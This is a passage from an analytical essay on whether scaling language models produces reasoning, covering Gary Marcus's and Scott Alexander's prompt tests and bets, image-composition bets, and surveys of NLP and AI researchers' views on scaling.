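Those who credit the networks point out that general systems received nothing like this. The staff of Cyc, a project begun in 1984, have written by hand more than 25 million axioms, such as "a daughter is a child". Reasoning models have no such store of facts, no grammar and no logic engine. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) reports that researchers have found intermediate symbolic representations inside language models that nobody built in. Sun (2026), in *The Changing Role of Symbolic Methods in Artificial Intelligence*, asks why an intelligent system needs to reason with explicit symbols, given how far current models have come with little of it.

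Running code is the hardest case to classify. When a model writes a program to multiply two long numbers, the interpreter does the exact multiplication, and Marcus is right that the network does not. But the network learned in training to identify when multiplication is needed, write the program and interpret the result. The doubters of 2018 to 2022 questioned whether a network could work out what to compute, and rarely denied that a computer could multiply. A model that uses an interpreter in this way is evidence against their doubt.

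Sutton's position shows how much of the dispute is about words. He told *Nature*, in the article that Scientific American reprinted, that the bitter lesson still applies and that adding "a symbolic, more manually crafted element is probably a mistake". Yet his 2019 essay names search as one of the two methods that keep winning, and Marcus's side counts search through possible moves or proofs as symbolic AI. The best chess program, Stockfish, combines a neural network with such a search, so both men can cite it in support of their views. Sutton also criticizes language models, but he thinks they contain too much human knowledge, while Marcus thinks they contain too little. Sutton told Patel in September 2025 that they imitate what people say instead of learning from the results of their own actions, and that he expected systems that learn from experience to replace them.

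On the wide reading, which counts the software attached to a network as part of the scaled system, the claim that scaled systems would not reason is false. The same systems also support Marcus's advice to combine networks with explicit programs. The stronger belief that researchers would have to design the symbolic machinery for reasoning themselves was wrong, at least for general systems. But if scaling includes any software that an engineer attaches to a network, the enthusiasts' claim that scaling is enough rules out almost nothing.

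### Revenue and share prices

Both sides also cite financial evidence. In *Scaling is over, the bubble may be deflating, LLMs still can’t reason* (April 2025), Marcus listed a one-third fall in the share price of Nvidia, which makes most AI chips, among the evidence for his views. In November 2026, after markets lost $2.5 trillion in a day, he wrote that the generative AI bubble may finally have popped. Enthusiasts point to AI companies' rapid revenue growth.

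A share price is a poor test of whether neural networks reason, because it changes with investors' expectations of a company's earnings. It can fall because of interest rates, a new competitor or an earlier price that was too high, while the models stay the same. Nvidia's shares were down in April 2025 and had recovered to a record by July, but neither movement showed a change in networks' ability to reason. Marcus himself predicted that many companies would end up with similar models and compete away their profits, which could happen just as easily if all the models reasoned perfectly. Revenue is no better as a test, because people pay for a program that drafts emails whether or not it understands them.

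If investors withdraw, laboratories may never build a model a hundred times larger than today's, and the narrow claim about pretraining would go untested at that size.

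## Claims of impossibility against dated forecasts and bets

Share prices reflect what investors expect, but doubters and enthusiasts also left a record about the models themselves. They published lists of prompts, graded the answers, offered each other bets and occasionally settled one. Marcus appears in this record most often, partly because he and Ernest Davis published their raw results, which few others on either side did.

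### From a theory to a forecast

Turning a theory into a forecast takes four claims, which writers seldom separate:

- The limit: systems of a certain kind lack something, such as a model of the world.
- The task: nothing can do a certain task without it.
- The failure: today's systems of that kind fail at the task.
- The extrapolation: larger systems of that kind will fail at it too.

If the limit is real and the task needs what the network lacks, the extrapolation follows without anyone observing a failure. In practice, observed failures were the main evidence for the limit. They are weak evidence, because a network can also fail when it is too small or when the prompt does not make clear what the person wanted.

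Each of these arguments claims that a model lacks some ability and that a certain task requires it. When a later model succeeds at the task, one of the claims must be wrong, but the success doesn't show which. Bender and Koller were wrong about what their example, a sum, required, since a network can learn arithmetic from text. LeCun, whose example was an object on a table, was wrong about the limit, since text contains more everyday physics than he thought. Someone who wants to defend the limit can always decide that the task never needed the missing ability.

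Even a true theory does not give a forecast of AI progress, because developers may supply what is missing. The chance that a task stays out of reach until some date, for the reason the theory gives, is

P(stall) = P(the limit is real) × P(the task needs what is missing) × P(nobody supplies it by then)

where each probability assumes that the conditions before it hold. Someone who is 80 percent sure of the limit, 80 percent sure about the task, and thinks there is a 40 percent chance that nobody will fill the gap should put the chance of such a stall at about 26 percent. Confidence in the theory is compatible with betting against the stall.

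### Dreyfus and Searle as forecasters

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made this kind of argument decades before language models, in *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, which he wrote for the RAND Corporation in 1965. He argued that people cope with ambiguity by drawing on context and on things at the edge of their attention, and that programs that follow explicit rules have no equivalent. He expected the field's early successes to give way to disappointment. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell had already predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years.

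In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, Kaj Sotala and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh assessed five famous AI predictions, including those of Dreyfus and Searle. They thought Dreyfus had done remarkably well for an outsider. The optimism of 1965 faded, strong chess programs took far longer than Simon and Newell had predicted, and ambiguity in language proved as hard as Dreyfus had claimed. They judged that he was often right for the right reasons, and that his main mistake was to take his conclusions to extremes, such as suggesting that computers might already be close to their limits.

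Dreyfus had good reasons to doubt the rule-following programs of his day, but his argument failed when he extended it to digital computers in general. A neural network that picks up context from examples also runs on a digital computer, and it works much more like the people he described than like the programs he attacked.

Searle's argument is harder to assess as a prediction because he claimed a limit but named no task at which a machine would fail. It was sound as a warning that Schank's story programs understood less than their makers claimed, but it implies nothing about what later programs could do.

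### Nine prompts for GPT-2

In *GPT-2 and the Nature of Intelligence* (The Gradient, January 2020), Marcus treated GPT-2 as a test of John Locke's idea that the mind starts out blank and learns everything from experience. He gave the model the beginnings of sentences to finish. He thought the results were bad enough to show that it was "time to consider investing in different approaches".

Two and a half years later, Scott Alexander gave nine of the failed prompts to a newer version of GPT-3. The table contains shortened versions of the prompts and answers from *My Bet* (June 2022), a post on his blog Astral Codex Ten.

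| Prompt | GPT-2 | Newer GPT-3 | Alexander's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two trophies on a table, then another | five | three | Right |
| One cookie on each of four plates | 24 | 4 | Right |
| I left my keys in a pub and went home; they are now | on an old genie in a tower | in my purse | Wrong |
| A water bottle breaks and all the water comes out, leaving | a few drops of beer | a third of a litre of water | Wrong |
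| If you drink bottles of hydrochloric acid | you get sick of it | you probably die | Right |
| If you drop an anvil on your foot | it cramps | it bleeds | Debatable |
| I grew up in Mykonos and speak fluent | Creole | Greek | Right |
| I grew up in Trenton and speak fluent | Spanish | Spanish | Debatable |
| I grew up in Hamburg and speak fluent | English | German | Right |

That makes between five and seven right out of nine. Alexander was generous in places, since the model's fluent German included a statement that it was not a native speaker.

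Some of the wrong answers came from the form of the prompt. Few Americans mention that they speak fluent English, so "Spanish" is a sensible guess for someone who grew up in Trenton. When Alexander wrote instead that someone grew up there and asked for their most likely first language, GPT-3 answered English. When he asked directly where the keys were, it answered that they were on the table in the bar. In an earlier rerun, *Is GPT-3 capable of reasoning?*, GPT-3 handled all of Marcus's examples after a prompt that introduced the speaker as Stephen Hawking, a very smart man who answers correctly.

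GPT-2's failures on the counting prompts were real, but they disappeared in a larger network with much the same design, so extrapolating from them was a mistake. Its answer to the Trenton prompt was never clear evidence of a failure. Marcus wrote only that GPT-2 had failed "so far", not that a larger model would fail, but his advice to invest elsewhere makes little sense unless he expected larger models to keep failing.

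### Six prompts for GPT-3

Marcus and Davis repeated the exercise in August 2020 in *GPT-3, Bloviator* (Marcus and Davis, 2020), an article for MIT Technology Review. They complain that OpenAI had put off their requests for access, so a colleague, Douglas Summers-Stay, had to run the tests for them.

Marcus and Davis published the full results separately in *Experiments testing GPT-3's ability at commonsense reasoning*, counting 71 successes, 70 failures and 16 flawed answers in 157 runs. They called these totals "essentially meaningless" because they had first tried their prompts on a game powered by GPT-3 and dropped those it handled well. They also firmly discouraged anyone from using the list to measure progress, but both sides did so in 2022.

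Alexander took six prompts on which GPT-3 had failed:

- Someone adds a teaspoon of grape juice to cranberry juice and drinks it. GPT-3 had the drinker die, while the newer version had them take a sip to check the taste.
- A dining table is too wide for a doorway. GPT-3 sawed the door in half, while the newer version took the legs off the table.
- Someone stirs lemonade with a cigarette. GPT-3 wandered off to the Cremation Association of North America, while the newer version complained of ash in the drink.
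- Someone has not yet collected their clothes from the dry cleaner's. GPT-3 answered that it had a lot of clothes, while the newer version said where they were.
- A lawyer with stained trousers considers wearing a bathing suit to court. The newer version knew that this was improper but offered excuses for it, and Alexander gave it half a point.
- Penny objects to buying Jack a top because he already has one. The newer version added that he would like a bottom, which earned nothing.

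The total was 4.5 out of 6. Davis and Marcus replied that this method could detect only improvement, because Alexander had tested nothing that the old version got right. Their records from 2020 support them. Summers-Stay had run most prompts at two settings, one more random than the other. In one of two runs on each prompt, the original GPT-3 had also taken the table apart and had given a sensible reason for not stirring lemonade with a cigarette. So it had already got one run right on two of the four prompts that Alexander counted as fixed.

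Davis and Marcus (2022), in *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3*, reran all 80 prompts on the newer version and counted 40 successes, 32 failures and 8 flawed answers. The success rate had risen from 45 to 50 percent, a difference that chance could easily produce. The newer version also did worse on some prompts. Asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but five in 2022.

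They graded strictly, and they had publicly criticized the system they were grading. They failed one otherwise fine answer because it suggested eating soup with a fork. But they compared the two versions on the whole list, which Alexander had not done, and they were probably right that his six prompts exaggerated the change. The comparison also had little to do with size, the subject of his post, because as far as outsiders know, the newer GPT-3 was no larger than the first and differed mainly in its further training. The change from GPT-2 to GPT-3 was a much better test of scaling.

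### Does the underlying problem remain?

Marcus, in *What does it mean when an AI fails?*, accepted that GPT-3 was more likely than GPT-2 to answer any given prompt correctly, but denied that this mattered much. He and Davis had complained about failures in six areas: biological, physical, social and practical reasoning, keeping track of objects and people, and staying on the subject. He wrote that larger models had fixed particular examples with "zero qualitative change", because they still had no model of the world. He offered to bet that if GPT-4 had basically the same architecture and more data, he and Davis would find many failures of physical, temporal and causal reasoning within a day of getting access.

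Alexander declined on Astral Codex Ten because he expected them to find many failures too. He doubted that a silly mistake shows a missing faculty. A five-year-old he knew scored 73 percent on Marcus's questions, against 63 percent for GPT-3, and he pointed out that nobody concludes a five-year-old lacks a part of the brain that adults have. She was only one child, and he did the scoring. He also argued that the failures of two networks much smaller than a brain are poor evidence about a larger network, particularly when the larger of the two did better. He put the chance that scaling alone would produce a world model close to 50 percent, and he objected that Marcus treated the question as closed.

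GPT-4's release in March 2023 allowed a partial test. The LessWrong post *GPT-4 solves Gary Marcus-induced flubs* reports that it correctly answered all 15 prompts from Alexander's post. By then the prompts had been on the web for months or years, so GPT-4 may have seen them in training. It did just as well on a couple of prompts that one commenter had changed, which is some evidence against memorization, but the sample is very small. Another commenter pointed out that the web copies included GPT-3's bad answers, which a system that only copied would have repeated.

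Marcus agreed that GPT-4 was undoubtedly better than GPT-3, but mocked its inability to handle the word "third", as in the third word of a sentence. The mistake is real and strange, but it probably comes from the way the model receives text, in fragments that don't line up with words and letters, and it isn't on his list of six kinds of reasoning. He could easily have found "lots of" failures of the kinds he had named, but nobody settled how many that was or how hard he would have had to look. The condition about the architecture was useless too, because OpenAI had disclosed neither the design nor the training data, as Marcus complained in *GPT-4's successes, and GPT-4's failures*.

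He was right in his reply that the models would stay unreliable, and that someone who looked for mistakes would find them. His other claim, that particular kinds of everyday reasoning would stay hard, has held up much worse. A commenter on the GPT-4 post argued that if it were true, somebody should be able to build a test of such reasoning that stays hard from one model to the next. Chollet's ARC, a test of a related kind, stayed hard for about five years, from November 2019 until OpenAI's o3 in December 2024.

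### A fox wearing lipstick

Alexander's post on GPT-3 grew out of an argument about image generation. DALL-E 2, OpenAI's 2022 image generator, drew the things in a prompt but confused how they were related. Asked for an astronaut holding a fox wearing lipstick, it might put the lipstick on the astronaut. Alexander thought a few months of research would fix most such problems. A reader called Vitor thought the system had no model of the world, so the problems went to "the very heart of the issue" and truly solving them would take something close to general intelligence.

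They agreed on terms in June 2022, which Astral Codex Ten's *Now I Really Won That AI Bet* sets out. On 1 June 2025 they would give the best available image model five prompts and let it draw ten pictures for each:

- a library scene in stained glass, where a woman has a raven on her shoulder and the raven has a key in its mouth
- an oil painting of a man in a factory looking at a cat in a top hat
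- digital art of a child riding a llama through a desert, with a bell on the llama's tail
- a 3D render of an astronaut in space holding a fox that wears lipstick
- pixel art of a farmer in a cathedral holding a red basketball

Alexander would win $100 if, for at least three prompts, one of the ten pictures was right in every particular. Gwern would settle disagreements.

Three months later, in Astral Codex Ten's *I Won My Three Year AI Progress Bet In Three Months*, Alexander claimed victory. He thought Google's Imagen had got the cat, the llama and the basketball right. Imagen would not draw people, so he had asked for robots instead, and he accepted the last robot although it did not look much like a farmer. The data-labelling company Surge AI had ten of its raters judge the pictures. They clearly passed only the cat. They split evenly on whether a globe on the llama's rear was a bell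 on its tail. None thought the robot was a farmer or stood inside a cathedral, and Alexander withdrew his claim.

Surge AI tried again in January 2024. Chen (2024), in *DALL·E 3 and Midjourney Fail Astral Codex Ten's Image Generation Bet*, reports that DALL-E 3 passed on the cat and the farmer and that Midjourney passed on nothing. None of DALL-E 3's ten attempts showed the key in the raven's mouth. Alexander had predicted in 2022 that a much larger but otherwise similar DALL-E 3 would solve all these problems, so the result was a setback for his theory. The enthusiasts had been overconfident too. Forecasters on Metaculus' *In 2023, will an image model win Scott Alexander's bet on compositionality* (2022) had put the chance of a win that year at 90 percent.

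By December 2024, a LessWrong user had claimed in *Checking in on Scott's composition image bet with Imagen 3* that Google's Imagen 3 got four of the five prompts right. Alexander counted three in a similar set of pictures, but nobody ruled on either set. On the agreed date, ChatGPT's GPT-4o got all five right on the first try. Gwern ruled that Alexander had won, accepting the basketball as red because the whole picture had a yellow tint.

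In *Scott Alexander's Misleading Victory Lap*, Marcus agreed that Alexander had won his bet but denied that this showed a general ability to combine parts. He pointed out that the prompts had been public for three years and that a company could train a model on pictures made to fit them. GPT-4o failed four times in a row when he asked it for five characters on a stage, including a five-legged dog, a three-headed bear and a doctor carrying a bicycle without wheels.

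Memorizing the prompts is a less likely explanation than it first seems, because DALL-E 3 had also had more than a year to benefit from their publicity. GPT-4o also succeeded on a new prompt of Marcus's, about a scientist in a nightclub with a frisbee and a basketball. Marcus's five-character prompt was harder than anything in the bet, and GPT-4o also failed a harder prompt that Alexander wrote, with a fox, a newspaper, a raven and a key. Marcus attributes the failures to a limit inherent in language models and predicts that such counterexamples will still be easy to find at the end of 2027, while Alexander compares them to the mistakes of a person trying to remember a long instruction after hearing it once.

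Vitor's argument failed because a system far short of general intelligence can draw a fox in lipstick. But the bet did not show that size alone would be enough, because its terms allowed any image model. GPT-4o draws pictures with the same kind of network that produces its text, while DALL-E 2 and 3 started from noise and gradually refined it.

### "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall"

*Nautilus* published Marcus's essay *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* in March 2022. In 2024, he reviewed 21 points from it in *Two years later, deep learning is still faced with the same fundamental challenges*. He marked most of them as still true, the rest as open or pending, and none as false.

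Few of the points could have turned out false by 2024. Many describe the present, such as the claims that deep learning systems make stupid errors, that GPT-3 spreads misinformation, and that machines are a long way from genuinely understanding language. The essay answered OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's promise of computers that read legal documents and give medical advice with "Maybe, but maybe not," which no outcome could contradict.

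Marcus's best checkable point concerns a forecast by Geoffrey Hinton, one of the founders of deep learning. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because neural networks would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Marcus noted in 2022 that no radiologist had lost a job to a network, and this was a fair criticism of Hinton. His claim about driverless cars was weaker. In March 2024 he wrote that there was still no commercial rollout, but Waymo had been selling driverless rides in Phoenix since 2020 and in San Francisco since 2023. Waymo relies on detailed maps and several kinds of sensor, so its success doesn't show that scaling alone works.

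Readers remembered the title of Marcus's essay, "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall", and whether it was right depends on what "wall" means. It was wrong if it meant that progress was about to stop, as GPT-4 showed within about a year, but it held up if it meant that larger models would still fabricate and make reasoning errors. Marcus said in 2024 that he would soften the title slightly, since there can be progress in some directions without progress in all.

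In a comment on Astral Codex Ten, he later restated his main 2022 claim: "pure scaling of training data" would not solve fabrications and reasoning. This version is clearer but almost impossible to test now, because the leading laboratories have all added reinforcement learning and tools to scaling.

### Bets for money

Marcus has also offered bets with dates and stakes, which are much easier to judge. In May 2022 he offered Elon Musk $100,000 that artificial general intelligence would not arrive by the end of 2029. He proposed five tests:

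- understanding a film
- understanding a novel
- cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen
- writing 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a description
- turning mathematical proofs written in ordinary language into a form that a computer can check

Under the bet Marcus offered Musk, Marcus would lose if machines passed three of his tests. Musk never accepted. Metaculus has a question on whether machines will pass more than two of the tests before 2030, and at one point its forecasters put the chance at 97 percent.

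At the end of 2024 Marcus bet Miles Brundage, who had recently left OpenAI, that AI would not be able to do eight of ten listed tasks by the end of 2027. If Marcus wins, Brundage gives $20,000 to a charity of Marcus's choice, and if Brundage wins, Marcus gives $2,000 to one of Brundage's. At those odds Brundage should have taken the bet only if he thought he had at least about a 91 percent chance of winning. Three of the tasks are to write a book worthy of a Pulitzer Prize, write a screenplay worthy of an Oscar, and make a scientific discovery worthy of a Nobel Prize, so he cannot win unless AI can do at least one of them. The bet is still open, and GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are relevant to another of the tasks, learning a new video game within hours.

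These terms show how much the argument had changed. In 2020 Marcus's evidence was that a model couldn't count three trophies. By 2024 a bet he expected to win had to include prizewinning literature and science. He could answer, correctly, that the bet was about general intelligence rather than particular flaws. He could also say that his doubts had always been about general intelligence.

### Grading 2,218 claims

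In *Analysis of Gary Marcus's AI Claims Shows He's More Right Than Wrong*, davegoldblatt extracted 2,218 testable claims from the 474 posts that Marcus had published on Substack since May 2022 and scored them against the evidence as of 2 March 2026. Among the claims that could be checked, Marcus was right more often than wrong. He did best on specific technical points, such as the security weaknesses of AI systems.

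Two language models, Claude and ChatGPT, each graded the claims, and no person verified their verdicts. In a Hacker News discussion reproduced by frontpage, the dataset's author conceded that using a language model to judge claims about language models was the real weakness and that he had no clean answer to it. The headline figures come from Claude's verdicts, with no published table of the evidence behind each one. The two models agreed on the clearest groups of claims and disagreed on borderline ones. Anyone can spot-check the data, but for now the total is only a rough indication.

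The dataset would have another problem even if the grading were perfect. It scores each claim separately, so a post that correctly reports four errors and wrongly concludes that the approach is finished would score four out of five. One commenter suggested scoring chains of claims instead, and marking down true claims that people use to support a false one. Most people on both sides agreed about the errors but disagreed about the extrapolation from them, which makes up a small share of the claims counted. The dataset also begins after the GPT-2 and GPT-3 lists and "Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall" were published.

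### A version that could be scored

In-principle claims are hard to score because they lack a date and an agreed test, and they often leave the kind of system vague, so after a success people can argue that a different kind of system achieved it. Some authors also say in advance that success would not change their minds. The psychologist Steven Pinker, in *Will future deep learning models with more parameters and trained on more examples ...*, doubted that larger models would avoid the blunders Marcus and Davis had found. He added that even if they did, it would not show they were approaching general intelligence.

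The Intrinsic Perspective's *How AI's critics end up serving the AIs* accuses nearly all critics of shifting the definition of "intelligent" as systems improve. A commenter on the GPT-4 post offered a reasonable defence. Nobody has an exact definition of human intelligence, so the only way to test a claim that a machine has it is to keep looking for things people can do and the machine can't. That is a good reason to reject a claim that general intelligence has arrived, but not to expect the next model to fail at the same things as this one.

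Marcus's claim could be turned into a usable forecast that, before 2030, no network trained only to predict text will correctly answer 90 percent of 500 new questions about everyday situations on which adults average 95 percent. The forecaster would attach a probability of, say, 85 percent, and someone else would write the questions after the model's training had ended. This version specifies the system, the test, the human standard and the date, and its failure would count against the theory. It would also need a rule for what happens if nobody builds such a network by 2030, which is likely because developers have little reason to train on text prediction alone.

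A second forecast would cover any AI system, not only text predictors. Anyone who wants to know how fast AI will improve needs this forecast, but the theories offer little basis for it. Alexander made a similar forecast in his June 2022 reply to Marcus. He gave a 66 percent chance that, before 2030, a language model based on deep learning would make few or no embarrassing errors on practical reasoning problems, and he suggested beating a ten-year-old as a possible test. He and Marcus would still have to agree on which errors count as embarrassing.

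## What surveys show about researchers' theories and expectations

Marcus and Alexander argued in public and were both unusually sure of themselves, so their debate is poor evidence of what most researchers thought. In May and June 2022, while they were arguing, Michael, Holtzman and colleagues surveyed people in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds systems to handle human language, about 32 disputed statements. The survey, *What Do NLP Researchers Believe?* (2022), took place shortly after Google announced PaLM and about five months before ChatGPT's release. Julian Michael, the first author, also wrote the essay about Bender and Koller's octopus.

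### Who answered

The team wanted the views of active researchers, defined as people with at least two papers in the last three years at venues of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the field's main professional body. Of the 480 people who completed the survey, 327 met this definition. The team counted 6,323 such researchers, so about one in twenty responded. All the results below come from the 327 active researchers.

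The respondents were not a random sample, since the team advertised the survey on Twitter, on mailing lists, in chat groups and with flyers at a conference in Dublin. Thirty-seven percent of respondents had heard of it through Twitter, and about 73 percent came from academia. The United States accounted for 58 percent of respondents but only 35 percent of ACL members, while Asia and the Pacific accounted for 8 percent of respondents but 26 percent of members.

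This imbalance affects the results. Among respondents in the United States, 61 percent thought that a model trained only on text could understand language, compared with 31 percent in Europe. Weighting the American answers by the US share of ACL's membership would lower the overall figure from 51 percent to roughly 46. Differences between people who chose to answer the survey and those who didn't are harder to correct for.

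### Seventeen percent

Respondents could agree, weakly agree, weakly disagree or disagree, with no neutral option. They could also decline to take a side, for example by calling the question ill-posed. The percentages count weak agreement as agreement and leave out those who declined, who were never more than 20 percent of respondents. The table shortens the statements.

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
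| With the computation and data that could exist this century, scaled-up versions of established existing techniques will solve practically any important NLP problem | 17% |
| Some important problems will require explicit representations of linguistic structure, such as syntax | 50% |
| Some important problems will require strong inductive biases designed by experts | 51% |
| Some model trained only on text, given enough data and computation, could understand language in a non-trivial sense | 51% |
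| Some model trained also on images or other data could do so | 67% |
| Tests that use only text can, in principle, measure how well a model understands language | 36% |
| Recent large-scale models are significant steps toward artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 57% |
| The field focuses too much on scaling up models | 72% |

The wording made it easy to side against scale. Anyone who could think of one important application that larger models would never handle had to reject the scaling statement, and one application was also enough reason to agree that linguistic structure or expert-designed biases were necessary.

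Even so, at least 32 percent of respondents must have both rejected the scaling statement and denied that expert-designed biases were necessary, since 83 percent did the first and 49 percent did the second. Presumably they expected progress to require something else, such as a better way of training networks. When Michael and colleagues asked where the most influential advances of the next ten years would come from, the most popular answer, with 33 percent, was better ways of formulating problems and designing tasks.

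The answers on understanding roughly follow the symbol grounding argument. Agreement that models could understand language rose by 16 points when the question included training on images and other data, which would make sense if some researchers thought, like Bender and Koller, that the obstacle was training on text alone. But a third of respondents still said no, which is closer to Searle's position. Michael and colleagues deliberately left "understand" undefined, so some of the disagreement may have been about the word.

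Most respondents also denied that text-only tests could measure understanding, so their views on whether models could understand implied little about how well the models would score on such tests.

### What researchers thought their colleagues believed

After each group of statements, respondents guessed what share of the field would agree, in bands of 20 percentage points. Their guesses for the scaling statement averaged 47 percent, but only 17 percent agreed, and this gap was the largest error in the survey. They also underestimated support for linguistic structure and expert-designed biases by 12 to 19 points. A sceptic in 2022 could easily have thought the field was evenly divided over the strong claim for scale, when most researchers rejected it. Gwern had complained two years earlier that few people believed in scaling, and that was still true of these researchers.

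Michael and colleagues suggest that the public discussion of large models gave people the wrong impression of how many researchers were enthusiastic about scaling. Some of the error probably comes from the method. The team counted each guess as the midpoint of its range, so no guess could count as less than 10 percent, and people who have no idea tend to choose the middle. Respondents also guessed far too low on popular statements. On average they guessed that 53 percent wanted the field to draw more on neighbouring sciences, when 82 percent did. That error was almost as large as the one about scaling, so that one was not unusual. Respondents who were completely confident in their guesses did slightly worse than those who were only slightly confident.

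### Which beliefs went together

To find out whether someone's theory of language went with a particular view of scaling, Michael and colleagues calculated Spearman's rank correlation for each pair of statements. For one statement, this method puts respondents in order from strongest disagreement to strongest agreement and replaces each answer with its place in the order. People who gave the same answer share the average of their places. The correlation compares the places for the two statements:

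ρ = covariance of the two sets of places / product of their standard deviations

The rank correlation between two survey statements is 1 if the answers to both put respondents in the same order, −1 if one order is the reverse of the other, and around 0 if the two orders are unrelated. It uses ranks because nobody knows whether the step from "disagree" to "weakly disagree" is as large as the step from "weakly agree" to "agree".

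The table shows how agreement that a text-only model could understand language correlated with agreement on five other statements.

| Other statement | ρ |
|---|---|
| Recent models are significant steps toward AGI | +0.42 |
| Scaling existing techniques will solve practically any important problem | +0.30 |
| NLP should draw more on neighbouring sciences | −0.30 |
| The field focuses too much on scale | −0.35 |
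| Some problems will require explicit linguistic structure | −0.38 |

With 327 people, a correlation stronger than 0.11 in either direction is unlikely to be due to chance. All five correlations pass that threshold, but they are moderate. If two yes-or-no questions each split people in half, a correlation of 0.42 would mean that 71 percent of those who said yes to the first question also said yes to the second, compared with 29 percent of those who said no to the first. For a correlation of 0.30, the figures would be 65 and 35 percent.

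All five are in the expected direction. People who thought that text was enough for understanding tended to have a higher opinion of scaling and to see less need for linguistics. But because 51 percent accepted the statement about understanding and only 17 percent accepted the one about scaling, at least about two thirds of the people who thought a text-only model could understand language must have rejected the scaling statement.

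Researchers' attitudes to scale correlated with their political views at least as strongly as with their theoretical ones. Those who thought the field focused too much on scale also tended to think that private firms had too much influence on it (+0.43) and that the carbon footprint of training was a major concern (+0.38). The correlation with believing that linguistic structure is necessary was slightly weaker (+0.34). Michael and colleagues think some researchers may resent industry's influence partly because it promotes expensive research that few others can afford. This resentment could also make people more willing to believe that the expensive approach will fail.

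The team also looked for broader camps using principal component analysis. This method finds the weighted sum of answers on which people differ most, then the sum on which they differ most among those unrelated to it, and so on. For each person the team used 101 numbers, which covered their opinions and facts such as their job and country. The leading component explained 11.7 percent of the variation, and the team named it "scaling maximalism". People with a high score on it tended to hold the following views:

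- Models trained only on text could understand language (weight 0.36).
- Models trained on other data too could understand it (0.29).
- The carbon footprint of training is not a major concern (0.29).
- The field does not focus too much on scale (0.28).
- Linguistic structure is not necessary (0.26).

The name is too strong for these views, since someone could hold them without thinking that scale would solve everything. The scaling statement is not among the five items with the most weight, perhaps because so few people agreed with it that the answers varied little.

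The next component, which the team called concern about fast progress, explained 5.5 percent of the variance, and it took 34 components to explain 80 percent. Michael and colleagues caution that none of the correlations is extremely strong and that individuals do not divide cleanly into optimists and pessimists. A respondent's view of linguistic structure only somewhat predicted their view of scaling.

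### Opinions without forecasts

The survey's respondents did not predict benchmark scores, so it cannot show whether researchers who denied that language models could understand language expected less progress than those who thought they could. Blaming the theory for low forecasts would require that comparison.

Three questions came close to asking for a forecast. One was about the main source of advances over the next decade. Another was whether at least one of the five most-cited systems in 2030 would take clear inspiration from the last 50 years of linguistics or cognitive science. Sixty-one percent thought this likely, which surprised Michael and colleagues because the most-cited systems of 2022 did not seem to meet that standard. The third was whether an "NLP winter", with funding and jobs falling to half their peak or less, would come within ten years. About 30 percent expected one,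 though only 7 percent agreed without qualification, and 62 percent expected one within thirty years. Respondents who expected a winter did not necessarily expect the models to stop improving. Michael and colleagues point out that they might have expected a few rich companies to take over the research, or NLP to merge into the rest of AI.

The scaling statement is too extreme to serve as a forecast. Someone who foresaw GPT-4 in detail in June 2022 could still have rejected the statement, because GPT-4 makes mistakes and leaves important problems unsolved. The phrase "established existing techniques" is also unclear. Reinforcement learning and chain of thought both existed by June 2022, but nobody had combined them into a reasoning model. A respondent who expected that combination could have agreed or disagreed, depending on whether they considered it a scaled-up version of existing techniques.

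The correlations also don't show which opinion came first. One researcher might have accepted the symbol grounding argument and concluded that scaling would disappoint. Another might have been impressed by GPT-3 and only then decided that text could teach meaning and that grammar did not need to be built in. Others may have taken both opinions from their supervisors or colleagues. Michael and colleagues suggest that answers fall between sincere belief and signalling, since people may agree with a statement because they identify with the camp it seems to belong to. They questioned each person once, so their data cannot separate these explanations. Answers from the same people before and after GPT-4 would be much more informative, since they could show whether researchers raised their expectations without changing their theory.

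### The AAAI survey

A larger part of the AI field answered a similar question almost three years later. In March 2025, the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published a report on the future of AI research. According to Smith (2025), in *Report on the future of AI research*, a panel of 24 experienced researchers wrote it between summer 2024 and spring 2025, so OpenAI released the first reasoning models while they were writing. The panel also surveyed 475 people. Academia was the main affiliation of 67 percent and corporate research of 19 percent, and 53 percent were in North America (AAAI, 2025).

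In the result that drew the most attention, 76 percent thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current AI approaches would produce AGI, as The Decoder's *Most AI researchers are skeptical about language models achieving AGI* reports. The difference between this figure and the 83 percent who rejected the scaling statement in 2022 is not good evidence that doubt had softened a little, because the two questions differ in almost every respect.

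| | 2022 survey | AAAI survey |
|---|---|---|
| Who answered | Active NLP authors | AI researchers from many fields, about a fifth of them students |
| What would be scaled | Established existing techniques | Current AI approaches |
| What it would have to achieve | A solution to practically any important NLP problem | AGI |
| Sceptical answer | Disagree or weakly disagree (83%) | Unlikely or very unlikely (76%) |

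The most important difference is that by early 2025 "current approaches" included reasoning models, which did not exist in 2022. Someone could therefore have given the sceptical answer both times and still have been wrong about how far the techniques of 2022 would go. "Unlikely" is also compatible with a substantial chance of success, perhaps one in five.

News reports made the finding sound stronger. Fortune (2025) presented it as support for LeCun's view that nobody will reach human-level AI just by scaling up large language models, and Live Science's *Current AI models a 'dead end' for human-level intelligence, scientists agree* replaced "current AI approaches" with "large language models". That change matters little, since people who doubt that all current approaches together would suffice should also doubt that language models alone would. "Dead end" is a more serious distortion, because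 a researcher may think that language models need a better memory, or a way to keep learning after training, and still expect them to be the main component of the first AGI.

The respondents may also have meant different things by AGI. Francesca Rossi, who chaired the panel, told IBM's *Beyond big models* that "different people mean different things when they talk about AGI". Michael and colleagues had left the term undefined too, and told respondents to use whichever definition they thought the community should adopt. *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey sent to 1,090 people and answered by about a tenth of them, defines AGI as AI that is better at STEM research than the best human scientists. A system could meet that definition and still fail Marcus's test of cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen, so a sceptic might answer differently under this definition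 than under their own.

### Symbols and bodies

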